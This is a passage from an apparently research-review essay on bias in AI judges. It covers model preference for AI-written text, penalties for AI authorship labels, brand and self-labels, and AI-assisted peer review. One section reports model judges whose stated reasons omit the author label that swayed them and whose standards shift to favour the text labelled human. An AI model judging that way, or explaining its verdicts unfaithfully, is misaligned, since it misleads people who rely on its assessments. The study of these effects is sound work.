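Nine in ten participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, so their preferences don't show that ChatGPT writes better poetry than Shakespeare. The researchers suspect that these participants preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

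Expert readers can reach the opposite verdict. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited writers from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts, the standard degree for creative writers. The writers wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same instructions.

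The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors. Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt in a share *p* of pairs, the ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))². Squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are, so the table also gives approximate shares.

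| AI text and question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better written | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned, better written | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

When the AI had only a prompt, trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers thought the AI's were somewhat better written. After the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its excerpts.

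Dhillon explained the split in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*. Trained readers disliked over-explained emotions and stock metaphors, while general readers cared more about clarity and flow. Fine-tuning seems to have removed many of the habits trained readers disliked. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

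Neither group is a perfect judge of quality. General readers barely agreed with one another about which excerpt was better. The trained readers agreed more, but they had also written the human excerpts. None judged their own work, though they may have recognised and favoured writing habits they had learned on similar courses.

The split also makes it harder to define bias as a gap between models and people. The two groups of human readers differed by about 30 points on the quality of the prompted excerpts, more than people and models differed over papers or films in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. A model that chose AI excerpts 57% of the time would look strongly biased compared with the trained writers but normal compared with the general readers.

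*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with writers who learned that they had preferred AI text. Many of them began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it, and less for the quality of the result. This resembles the authenticity explanation for the label penalty, because the writers had liked the text and objected to its origin.

### A possible counter-example from Rwanda

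*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show people favouring their own kind more than models do. Local clinicians and five AI models answered clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six other clinicians and five newer models then rated the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 criteria, and the researchers estimated how much each judge favoured its own "family".

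For the clinicians, "family" meant answers written by people, and the odds ratio for giving these a higher rating was 2.65, where 1 would mean no favouritism. The highest odds ratio for a model was 1.66, for Gemini 2.5 Pro rating answers from other Gemini models. GPT-5's was 1.23, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, rated answers from related models slightly lower, at 0.79. None of the models that wrote answers was related to Claude.

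But these clinicians rated every AI model's answers higher than those from local clinicians on every criterion, as *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) had already reported. Gemini 2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a 5-point scale.

The 2.65 must therefore be a relative figure. Perhaps the raters judged human answers more favorably than the other judges did, or than the length of those answers would predict, but still gave the AI answers higher marks. That's a guess, since Williams and colleagues don't reconcile the two results.

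It's also unclear whether the raters knew who wrote the answers. Neither article's description of the method mentions hiding authorship. By contrast, the physicians in a similar Kenyan project were blinded, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026).

Even without names, the Rwandan raters could probably have made a good guess at who wrote each answer, because the clinicians' answers were brief and the AI's were long and structured. The 2.65 could therefore partly reflect how raters felt about the suspected author. The raters also met to discuss any scores that differed by more than a point, so the final ratings aren't independent opinions. The result is weak evidence that people favour human writing in a blind test, and the raw scores suggest the opposite.

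### Does the gap persist with newer models?

The models that chose between products, papers and films date from 2023 and 2024. Experiments published in 2026 use much better writers and, in some cases, much better judges, and their results conflict.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) combined 100 short stories by Reddit users with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other recent models. People and one open-source model rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without being told who wrote it.

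People saw little difference between the AI and human stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, but the differences on the other nine qualities could have been due to chance. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality and creativity.

Averaged over the 11 qualities, the AI stories led by about 0.14 points with people and 0.40 with the model judge. Their lead in creativity was almost the same with both, 0.11 points with people and 0.10 with the model. It was statistically significant only with the model because the model's scores hardly varied. The model also had almost no room to rate the AI stories higher for creativity, since it gave the human stories 4.90.

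The human and AI stories were also written from different prompts, so one set may have had better premises. The comparison used only one judge, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial models.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used leading models as judges and found no preference for AI text. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarised Chinese web novels, scientific papers, news stories, recorded research talks and EU laws. Human raters ranked each set of five AI summaries alongside a human one, without knowing their sources. They preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

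The same five models also ranked the summaries, and the researchers excluded each model's judgments of its own work. The human summaries won even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. People and models largely agreed that the human summaries were more informative and more faithful to the source, while the AI ones did relatively well on coherence. Including the models' judgments of their own work reversed the order of the human and AI summaries for certain models and criteria.

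Professional writing doesn't seem to explain the human advantage. Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write new summaries without AI. Human raters gave these an even larger lead in informativeness and faithfulness than they gave the originals.

The results may differ because the judges of summaries could check them against the source document. They also had to score informativeness and faithfulness as well as rank the summaries. A model choosing between two product descriptions has nothing to check them against, so style may count for more. The same is true of short stories.

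Other results fit this explanation less well. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), Llama and Gemma models of various sizes preferred AI summaries to human ones, even when smaller models had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries had little wording in common. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, freely downloadable models preferred AI-written German clinical text to human-written text. Replacing the expert panel with a model judge reversed the winner in 41.7% of the pairs, though a preference for AI writing may not explain all of those reversals. By contrast, the models in Haverals and Martin's tests with reworded labels chose the AI version about half the time when they weren't shown who wrote it.

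The gap persists, but it depends heavily on the task and the judge. Open models still show it in several experiments, while the strongest recent judges didn't show it when they ranked summaries. None of these newer experiments repeats the product choices, where the gap was widest, so it's unclear whether a current shopping assistant would still favour the AI-written description.

### Where the preference may come from

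Models probably prefer AI writing partly because it is familiar to them. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. AI writing tends to be predictable. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' experiment gave less predictable stories lower scores on all 11 qualities, including surprise. Length may also contribute, since Gemini and Claude favoured longer answers far more than the Rwandan clinicians did. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, seem to explain less. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that these stages make a model's own writing more predictable but barely change how strongly it favours predictable writing as a judge.

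## Do models also mark work down when told AI made it?

Models usually do mark work down when the prompt says that AI made it. In one large comparison, labels changed models' choices two and a half times as much as people's. In another, people and models reacted about equally. A text that wins a blind test can therefore lose once the judge is told that AI wrote it.

### The same pairs with and without labels

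Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, gave people and models the same task, using 30 of Queneau's style exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each exercise, GPT-4 received Queneau's plainest version of the anecdote that the exercises retell and a one-line instruction to rewrite it in a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. The researchers used GPT-4's output without picking its best attempts.

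The judges were 556 people and 13 models from eight companies, not including GPT-4. Each person compared five pairs, and each model compared every pair three times in each condition. All the judges chose the version that better captured the target style, which isn't quite the same as choosing the one they liked more. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

| Condition | People | Models |
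|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no preference. Correct labels lowered preference for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models. Labeling them as human-written raised it by 6.2 points among people and 14.7 among models.

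All 13 models favoured the human label more strongly than people did on average. Cohen's *h* for the gap between swapped and true labels was 0.28 for people. For models it ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the group.

The result might have depended on something peculiar to GPT-4's writing, so Haverals and Martin ran a second study in which GPT-4 and the other 13 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged all 14 models' versions against Queneau's. Across 17,596 choices, the models picked the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. Swapping the labels raised the AI version's share by 25.8 percentage points.

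These judges slightly preferred AI writing when they didn't know who wrote it, but the AI versions lost about 15 points when they were correctly labelled, more than enough to reverse that preference. A firm can't assume its own screening model would show this average penalty, because the penalty ranged from −6.7 points (a slight preference for the AI label) to 70 across the 196 combinations of judge and writer.

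Judging by the published shares for each exercise in the first study, labels seem to have mattered most when the models had no clear preference between the two texts. In 16 of the 30 exercises, GPT-4's version won between 25% and 75% of the models' blind choices, and swapping the labels moved its share by an average of about 47 percentage points. In the other 14, where the models clearly preferred one version, the average was about 20 points. Part of this difference arises because a share near 0% or 100% has less room to move. But a strong enough text could still win most choices when labelled as AI-written. GPT-4's "logical analysis" won 95% of the models' blind choices and 77% when correctly labelled.

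### How much was due to Queneau's name?

The labels in the first study weren't evenly matched, because "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" names a celebrated author and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" names a piece of software. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with different label wordings, but only for the models.

| Labels | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
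|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau and GPT-4 by name | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "a human" and "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

Neutral labels shrank the gap by a third, although Haverals and Martin call the size of the effect comparable across wordings. Most of the reduction came from the true labels. The AI text lost 19.6 points with true labels that named Queneau and GPT-4, but only 10.1 with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The gain from a false human label barely changed, from 14.7 points to 13.0. So roughly half of the original penalty on correctly labelled AI work seems to come from the names rather than the fact that AI wrote it.

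This also makes the two-and-a-half-fold difference between models and people less certain. The people saw Queneau's name too, and nobody has tested them with the neutral labels. With neutral labels, the models' gap is 1.7 times the people's original gap, but the people's gap might also have been smaller without the famous name. The models reacted more strongly to labels than people did on this task, but it is unclear how much more strongly.

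The people also paid attention to the labels. They took about 116 seconds per decision without labels and about 90 seconds with them, which suggests that the labels gave them a shortcut.

### News and health advice

*Penalizing Transparency?* found that models and people reacted about equally to a disclosure of AI assistance. The study used versions of a single health news article by a human journalist, half of which carried a line saying that AI tools had assisted in creating it. Each of the 1,970 human participants rated one version for trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality, and said how likely they would be to share it. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, gave another 2,520 ratings.

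The disclosure lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.112 points on the 7-point scale and Qwen's by 0.133. The penalty among people was also below 0.15 points. About a fifth of the people couldn't correctly recall whether the article had disclosed AI use, so the penalty was probably a little larger among those who noticed the disclosure.

These small penalties can be consistent with the large swings over Queneau. The news disclosure mentioned only AI assistance, a milder claim than AI authorship. The question format also matters, because even a tiny difference in ratings can decide a choice between two similar texts.

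The models' ratings also varied with the author's race and gender, which the study changed through a photo and short biography attached to the article. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated articles by Black authors 0.137 points higher than those by Asian authors, and Qwen rated articles by women 0.133 points higher than those by men. These advantages largely disappeared when the author disclosed AI help. Disclosure therefore lowered these models' ratings more for some authors than for others, whereas the penalty from people didn't depend significantly on race or gender. These results come from only one article and two small models, so they are a reason to test other systems but don't establish a general pattern.

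Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, varied both the real author and the label. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer from human professionals and one from GPT-4o, and matched the answers for length and format. They labelled each answer as either human-written or AI-generated. Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated their trust in them from 1 to 5.

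| Real author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust in both sets of answers, but people trusted GPT-4o's answers more under either label. Even with correct labels, GPT-4o's answers scored slightly higher, at 3.78 against 3.67.

Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task. All of them rated the AI-written answers higher, but rated answers lower when they were labelled as AI-generated. The label effect wasn't statistically significant for every model.

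Sun and colleagues also showed the models a meaningless tag in place of the author. Ratings with this tag were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label. This suggests that the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it.

### Do models process the label as people do?

A camera below the screen tracked the eyes of the 40 participants in the health experiment. They looked more at the label when it was "human" and more at the answer when the label was "AI", perhaps because the human label reassured them and the AI label made them check the content.

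Sun and colleagues looked for something similar inside models whose internal workings are open to inspection. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use numerical weights called attention to determine how much each token feeds into the next step. The researchers compared the average attention on the label with the average on the answer:

LogRatio = log(attention per label token ÷ attention per answer token)

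A value above zero means that a typical token in the label received more weight than a typical token in the answer. The value was above zero for every model and label, and higher for the human label than for the AI label. People also looked more at the human label.

They also measured how uncertain the models were about their ratings. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that a model assigns to the rating *y*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

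*E* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), summed over the ratings 1 to 5

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one rating and highest when it spreads its probability evenly across all five. It was generally higher when the answer was labeled as AI-written, so the models were less certain which rating to give.

The resemblance to people is suggestive, but the attention result is hard to interpret. The meaningless tag often received the most attention yet didn't lower trust, so attention to a label doesn't measure the label's influence. Sun and colleagues treat gaze and attention as accompanying a judgment, not as proof of what caused it. The change in ratings when only the label changes is much stronger evidence of the label's influence.

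### Italian stories with three kinds of author

*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) shows in the most detail what an AI label affects. ChatGPT wrote three children's stories in Italian, in the style of Roald Dahl. Four models then filled in a questionnaire about each story when it was labelled as written by a human, by an AI, or by both together. Each model did this 100 times for every combination of story and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires.

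| Question | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Boring (1–7) | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The penalty was largest on the question about prizes, at 0.74 points on a 5-point scale. That rating is partly a forecast of what prize committees will do, so a judge who expects them to reject AI stories should lower it even without thinking less of the story. The lower scores for beauty and excitement are better evidence that the label changed the models' assessment of the text.

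Models rated stories labeled as jointly written by a human and an AI almost as beautiful and exciting as those labeled as human-written, though the joint label lowered ratings more on questions about prizes and teaching. Raj and colleagues found that people, by contrast, marked down work by "a person using AI" as much as work by AI alone. The two experiments used different stories, languages and questions, so a direct comparison would be needed to confirm the difference.

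The authorship label hardly changed the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about whether the stories contained violence or discrimination. The general rating of inclusiveness was lower for stories labeled as written by an AI (3.83) than for those labeled as written by a human (4.08). But that question included an instruction to consider the stated authorship, so the models were following instructions.

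The 3,600 questionnaires also came from only four models, which answered repeatedly about three stories, all written by ChatGPT. They are therefore stronger evidence of how these models reacted to these stories than of how models react to fiction in general.

### "Another model", "your own" and named brands

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* shows that an AI label doesn't always lower the score a model gives, so models don't simply think less of AI work. The experiment used ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7. Nobody wrote a story, so no model could favour its own prose.

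Even without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings, partly because some models were better at the task. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above everyone else's, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selector and the severity of each judge, average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

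The labels had a clearer effect. When the prompt described a selection as "your own selection", judges scored it 0.43 points higher than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model". The selection's actual source made no significant difference.

Eight of the ten judges scored selections lower under the "another language model" label than with no label, by between 0.20 and 0.52 points. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no reliable change. All the judges except GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick scored selections higher under the "your own" label than with no label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

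Both labels attribute the work to an AI, but they had opposite effects on most judges, so the penalty must depend on more than AI authorship. It might be a reaction to anyone else's work, which the experiment can't rule out because none of its labels attributed the work to a human.

The researchers repeated the test with 90 AI-written research proposals, rated on a scale from 1 to 10. The "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

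Brand names can matter more than any of this. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write blog posts on ten topics, then judge all 30 posts with true labels, false labels and no labels. The name "Claude" generally raised a post's standing and "Gemini" lowered it, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini picked its own post as the best 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% of the time with true ones. When the same posts carried Claude's name, Gemini gave them 51% of its votes.

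When Claude was the judge, it picked its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled as Claude's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Ratings on specific qualities changed much less, by at most 12 percentage points. Thirty short posts are a small sample, and the brands' reputations may have changed since. But the shifts in preference are so large that the effect of saying "an AI wrote this" probably doesn't predict the effect of naming a particular product.

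The effect can also reverse from one text to the next. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, for example, Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when a label attributed it to a rival company's model, while Gemini scored a different text 0.28 points lower under such a label. An experiment with only one text, like the one with the news article, could therefore get an unusual result by chance.

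In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of the texts, but the researchers assigned the source labels arbitrarily. Both models favoured texts labelled as human over those labelled as AI, and texts labelled as AI over those whose source was labelled unknown. GPT-4o's preference over an unknown source was also stronger for a human expert than for an ordinary human.

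Swapping the human and AI labels moved the judges' choices by 4 to 6 points for explanations and by 16 to 22 points for stories. The result for stories is close to the gap Haverals and Martin found with neutral labels. The "AI" label's advantage over "unknown" was only 4 or 5 points in each test, so it may not be reliable. If it is, being vague about a text's origin could hurt an author more than admitting to AI use. Leaving the text unlabelled is different, because an "unknown source" label draws attention to the question of who wrote it.

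### What judges give as their reasons

When an author label affects a model's judgment, the model's stated reasons rarely mention it. In the tests with explanations and stories, the two judges' reasons covered clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned the human, AI or unknown label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the work with six models and found the same order of preference. The models mentioned the author label in at most 2% of their reasons.

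Haverals and Martin's more troubling finding is that the models' criteria changed with the label. Their best-known example is the lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, in this case *e*. Wright's version never uses it, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% of the time when it carried Queneau's name. GPT-4o Mini then wrongly praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Mistral Medium preferred it for being more readable and coherent, which has nothing to do with the rule.

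Haverals and Martin conclude that the models, unlike people, relaxed the rule when a text was labeled as human-written. People chose GPT-4's version 39% of the time when the labels were correct and 18% when they were swapped.

Both parts of this conclusion are open to doubt. Language models are bad at spelling tasks because they work with tokens rather than letters, so some may have missed the nine *e*s. The figures for people come from 12 choices out of 31 and 6 out of 33, a difference that chance could produce. When there were no labels, 47% of people chose GPT-4's version, so many of them apparently missed the *e*s too.

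The Cockney exercise is better evidence because judging it doesn't depend on counting letters. Wright respelled many of the words to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang such as "geezer". With true labels, the models chose GPT-4's version only 23% of the time, and several praised Wright's spelling as a serious attempt at the accent. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 now described Wright's text as "nearly incomprehensible", and the Qwen judge found it "caricatured". Either view of the respelling is defensible, but the models took whichever one favoured the version labelled as human.

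The order of the answers may partly explain why the models didn't mention the labels more often. Haverals and Martin told the models to name the winner before explaining, and Marioriyad and colleagues used an answer format that put the choice before the reason. An explanation given after a verdict can easily become a justification for it. A model that had to weigh both texts before deciding might mention the label more often.

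A model can mention a label in its reasons and still be swayed by it, however. The six-model experiment also labelled some texts as dating from 1950 and others from 2025. For the Reddit explanations, Gemma mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%. Swapping the dates still moved Gemma's choices by 37 points and Qwen's by 32 in favour of the newer label. A firm that wants to know whether its screening model penalises disclosed AI work therefore has to submit the same work twice with different labels, since it can't find out from the model's explanations.

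### Did models learn the penalty from people?

Haverals and Martin think models absorbed the penalty from people, and describe two ways this could have happened. "AI-generated" often appears near criticism in the human writing that models learn from, so the phrase could make critical words more likely when a model writes an evaluation. Later training on people's ratings of model answers might also teach a model to treat human judgment as the standard and to defer to anything that carries a human name. Sun and colleagues cautiously suggest a similar link to training on human preferences.

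The first route is plausible. It would explain why models from many companies apply the same penalty, since they learn from much of the same text. It could also explain the brand effects, if the models picked up the reputations of Claude and Gemini from what people wrote about them.

The second route is missing a step, because the people who provide ratings usually compare two answers that both came from AI models. Their ratings therefore contain little direct information about how they would treat human and AI work. Training on those ratings could still encourage a general deference to people, but that explanation is less direct, and none of these experiments tested it.

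Neither route obviously predicts that models would score work higher when it is labelled "your own". Models may also have learned from human writing that people tend to be fond of their own work. But an explanation that can be adjusted to fit both a penalty for AI work and a bonus for some of it is hard to prove wrong.

A rival explanation is that models give weight to almost any information in a prompt, because people usually include information when it matters. The date labels support this. In the first experiment, swapping "1950" and "2025" moved GPT-4o's choices between Reddit explanations by 30 points, compared with 4 points for the human and AI labels. This could explain why labels affect models so much, but not why the human label does better than the AI one. Human writing is still the most likely source of that preference.

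Some of the penalty might also be a reasonable inference. If AI writing was often poor in the period covered by a model's training data, the author's identity is a clue to quality when the texts alone don't show which is better. Labels mattered most for closely matched exercises, which fits this idea. But a judge that used the label only as a clue shouldn't need to change its standards for Cockney. It would also be wrong to keep using the clue after AI writing had improved.

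If models learned the penalty from people, their penalty should be largest where people's is largest. As a rough check, we can compare how much swapping the true labels changed people's and models' judgments on each of Queneau's 30 exercises. The two sets of changes have a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is mild support at best, because each exercise had only about 30 people per condition, which makes the human figures noisy. Also, when one text is clearly better, the label would have less effect on both people and models, which would produce some correlation even if models had learned nothing from people's prejudices.

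Testing the same model at different stages of its training would give better evidence. Some developers release both the finished assistant and an earlier version trained only to predict text. If the earlier version already favours the human label, the penalty probably comes from the human writing it was trained on. If the penalty appears only in the finished version, it comes from later training. Haverals and Martin used finished models, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

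The most direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, with people's comments about AI writing removed from one copy. If the penalty came from those comments, the model trained without them should have a smaller penalty. Researchers could also collect new human ratings, showing author labels to only some of the raters, and train a separate model on each set. A larger penalty in the model trained on the labelled ratings would show that human prejudice can pass to models through ratings, but it wouldn't prove that today's models acquired their penalty this way.

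## What happens in peer review, where people and models judge the same papers?

Machine-learning conferences are among the few places where people and models already judge the same work, and some publish the results. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper and write comments, and the authors reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews in a short report called a metareview and recommends that the organisers accept or reject the paper.

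Models now help write many reviews and metareviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found a substantial amount of AI wording in 26.65% of reviews and about 49% of metareviews at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but in only 3.31% of papers. For ICLR 2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Pangram, a company that makes an AI text detector, that AI generated 21% of about 75,000 reviews.

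The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to one of two rules. One banned models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, ran Pangram's detector on a sample of the reviews. It classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37.0% for papers under the looser rule. It classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

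These figures don't form a trend, because the detectors differ and the ICML count can include reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, less than half the detector's estimate. Reviewers may have under-reported their use and the detector may have over-counted it, so the true share probably lies in between. Of the 160 area chairs who answered, 75 had used a model for their duties, mostly to polish their writing or synthesize the reviews.

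### Are AI-assisted reviews kinder to AI-assisted papers?

Models preferred AI writing in Laurito and colleagues' blind tests, so reviewers who use models might favour papers written with models. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large AI conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

They inferred AI use from word frequencies. The method treats a document as a mixture of two vocabularies, *P* for human writing and *Q* for AI writing:

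(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*

It then finds the value of *α* that makes the document's sentences most probable. The researchers counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if *α* was above 0.15. They took *Q* from the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed some text by other models. They estimated AI use themselves rather than relying on a label shown to reviewers, so this is closer to a blind test than to a test of disclosure, though reviewers could still have suspected AI use.

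The main analysis covers ICLR 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted papers got lower ratings than other papers, whether or not the review was AI-assisted. Ratings for both kinds of paper were higher in AI-assisted reviews, but the difference was much larger for AI-assisted papers, which looks like favouritism.

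Research areas might explain this if some of them use more AI and also give different scores. Sharma and colleagues therefore fitted a regression:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*X* + *β*₂*T* + *β*₃*XT* + research area + noise

*Y* is the rating. *X* is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, and *T* is 1 for an AI-assisted review and 0 otherwise. *β*₂ is the extra rating that a human paper receives from an AI-assisted review, and *β*₃ is the further increase if the paper is also AI-assisted. *β*₃ was estimated at 0.376 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.221 to 0.532. Adjusting for research area made almost no difference.

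The regression still compares reviews of different papers. The researchers therefore took the 10,945 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-assisted review, and subtracted each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted ratings were higher by 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers and by 0.244 points for human papers. The difference between those two figures, 0.096 points, is the apparent favouritism that remains, down from 0.376. Its *p*-value is 0.058, so it could be due to chance.

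### Leniency towards weak papers

Sharma and colleagues attribute the pattern to paper quality. They set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its rating as a rough measure of quality. When that rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The gap was close to zero for better papers. AI-assisted papers are often weak, so they benefit more from this leniency even if the reviewers don't favour AI writing.

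In the published counts for the paired comparison, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into the weakest group (173 of 333), compared with about 28% of the human papers (2,595 of 9,436). If AI-assisted reviews scored that group 0.45 points higher than human reviews did, and scored all other papers the same, AI-assisted papers would gain roughly 0.11 points more on average than human papers. That is close to the 0.096 points that remained. Leniency can't explain the fall from 0.376, though, because a lenient review of a weak paper would still give a higher score than a human review of the same paper. Most of the original figure must have come from comparing different papers.

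The two methods disagree for papers of middling quality. When run separately on papers with a held-out rating of 5 or 6, the regression showed statistically significant extra kindness of about 0.5 points. The paired test found 0.08 points for papers rated 5 and −0.09 for papers rated 6, neither distinguishable from zero.

The paired test is the better design because it holds the paper fixed. But it had only 66 AI-assisted papers at one rating and 65 at the other, so it would usually miss a real preference of 0.2 or 0.3 points. The thin evidence is frustrating because these are papers of middling quality, and a fraction of a point can decide whether they are accepted.

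Among accepted ICLR papers, the regression found no significant extra leniency, and results for NeurIPS and ICML were similar. This evidence is weaker than it looks because papers need good ratings to be accepted, so looking only at accepted papers excludes many cases where one lenient review stood out from the others.

Human reviewers marked down only the weak AI-assisted papers. In the weakest group, they rated AI-assisted papers about one point lower than human papers. For papers with a held-out rating of 8 or more, the difference was close to zero. Ratings in AI-assisted reviews were also lower for weak AI-assisted papers, but by less.

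Reviewers may forgive AI wording in a strong paper and hold it against a weak one, or the AI-assisted papers in the weakest group may have been worse, since that group combines papers rated 1 with papers rated 3. Human ratings are also the measure of quality throughout. If human reviewers dislike AI wording, some AI-assisted papers are in the weakest group partly because of the reviewers' taste. The paired comparison limits how much this can matter, unless people who use models share the dislike.

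AI reviewers are still more lenient in general. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that each had one wholly human review and one wholly AI-generated one. Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. (The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness, while AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to bring up reproducibility.

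### When a model reviews alone

A reviewer who uses a model can ignore its opinion, so AI-assisted reviews don't show how a model would judge on its own. Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did and the others 1.62 points higher, a difference of 0.625 points.

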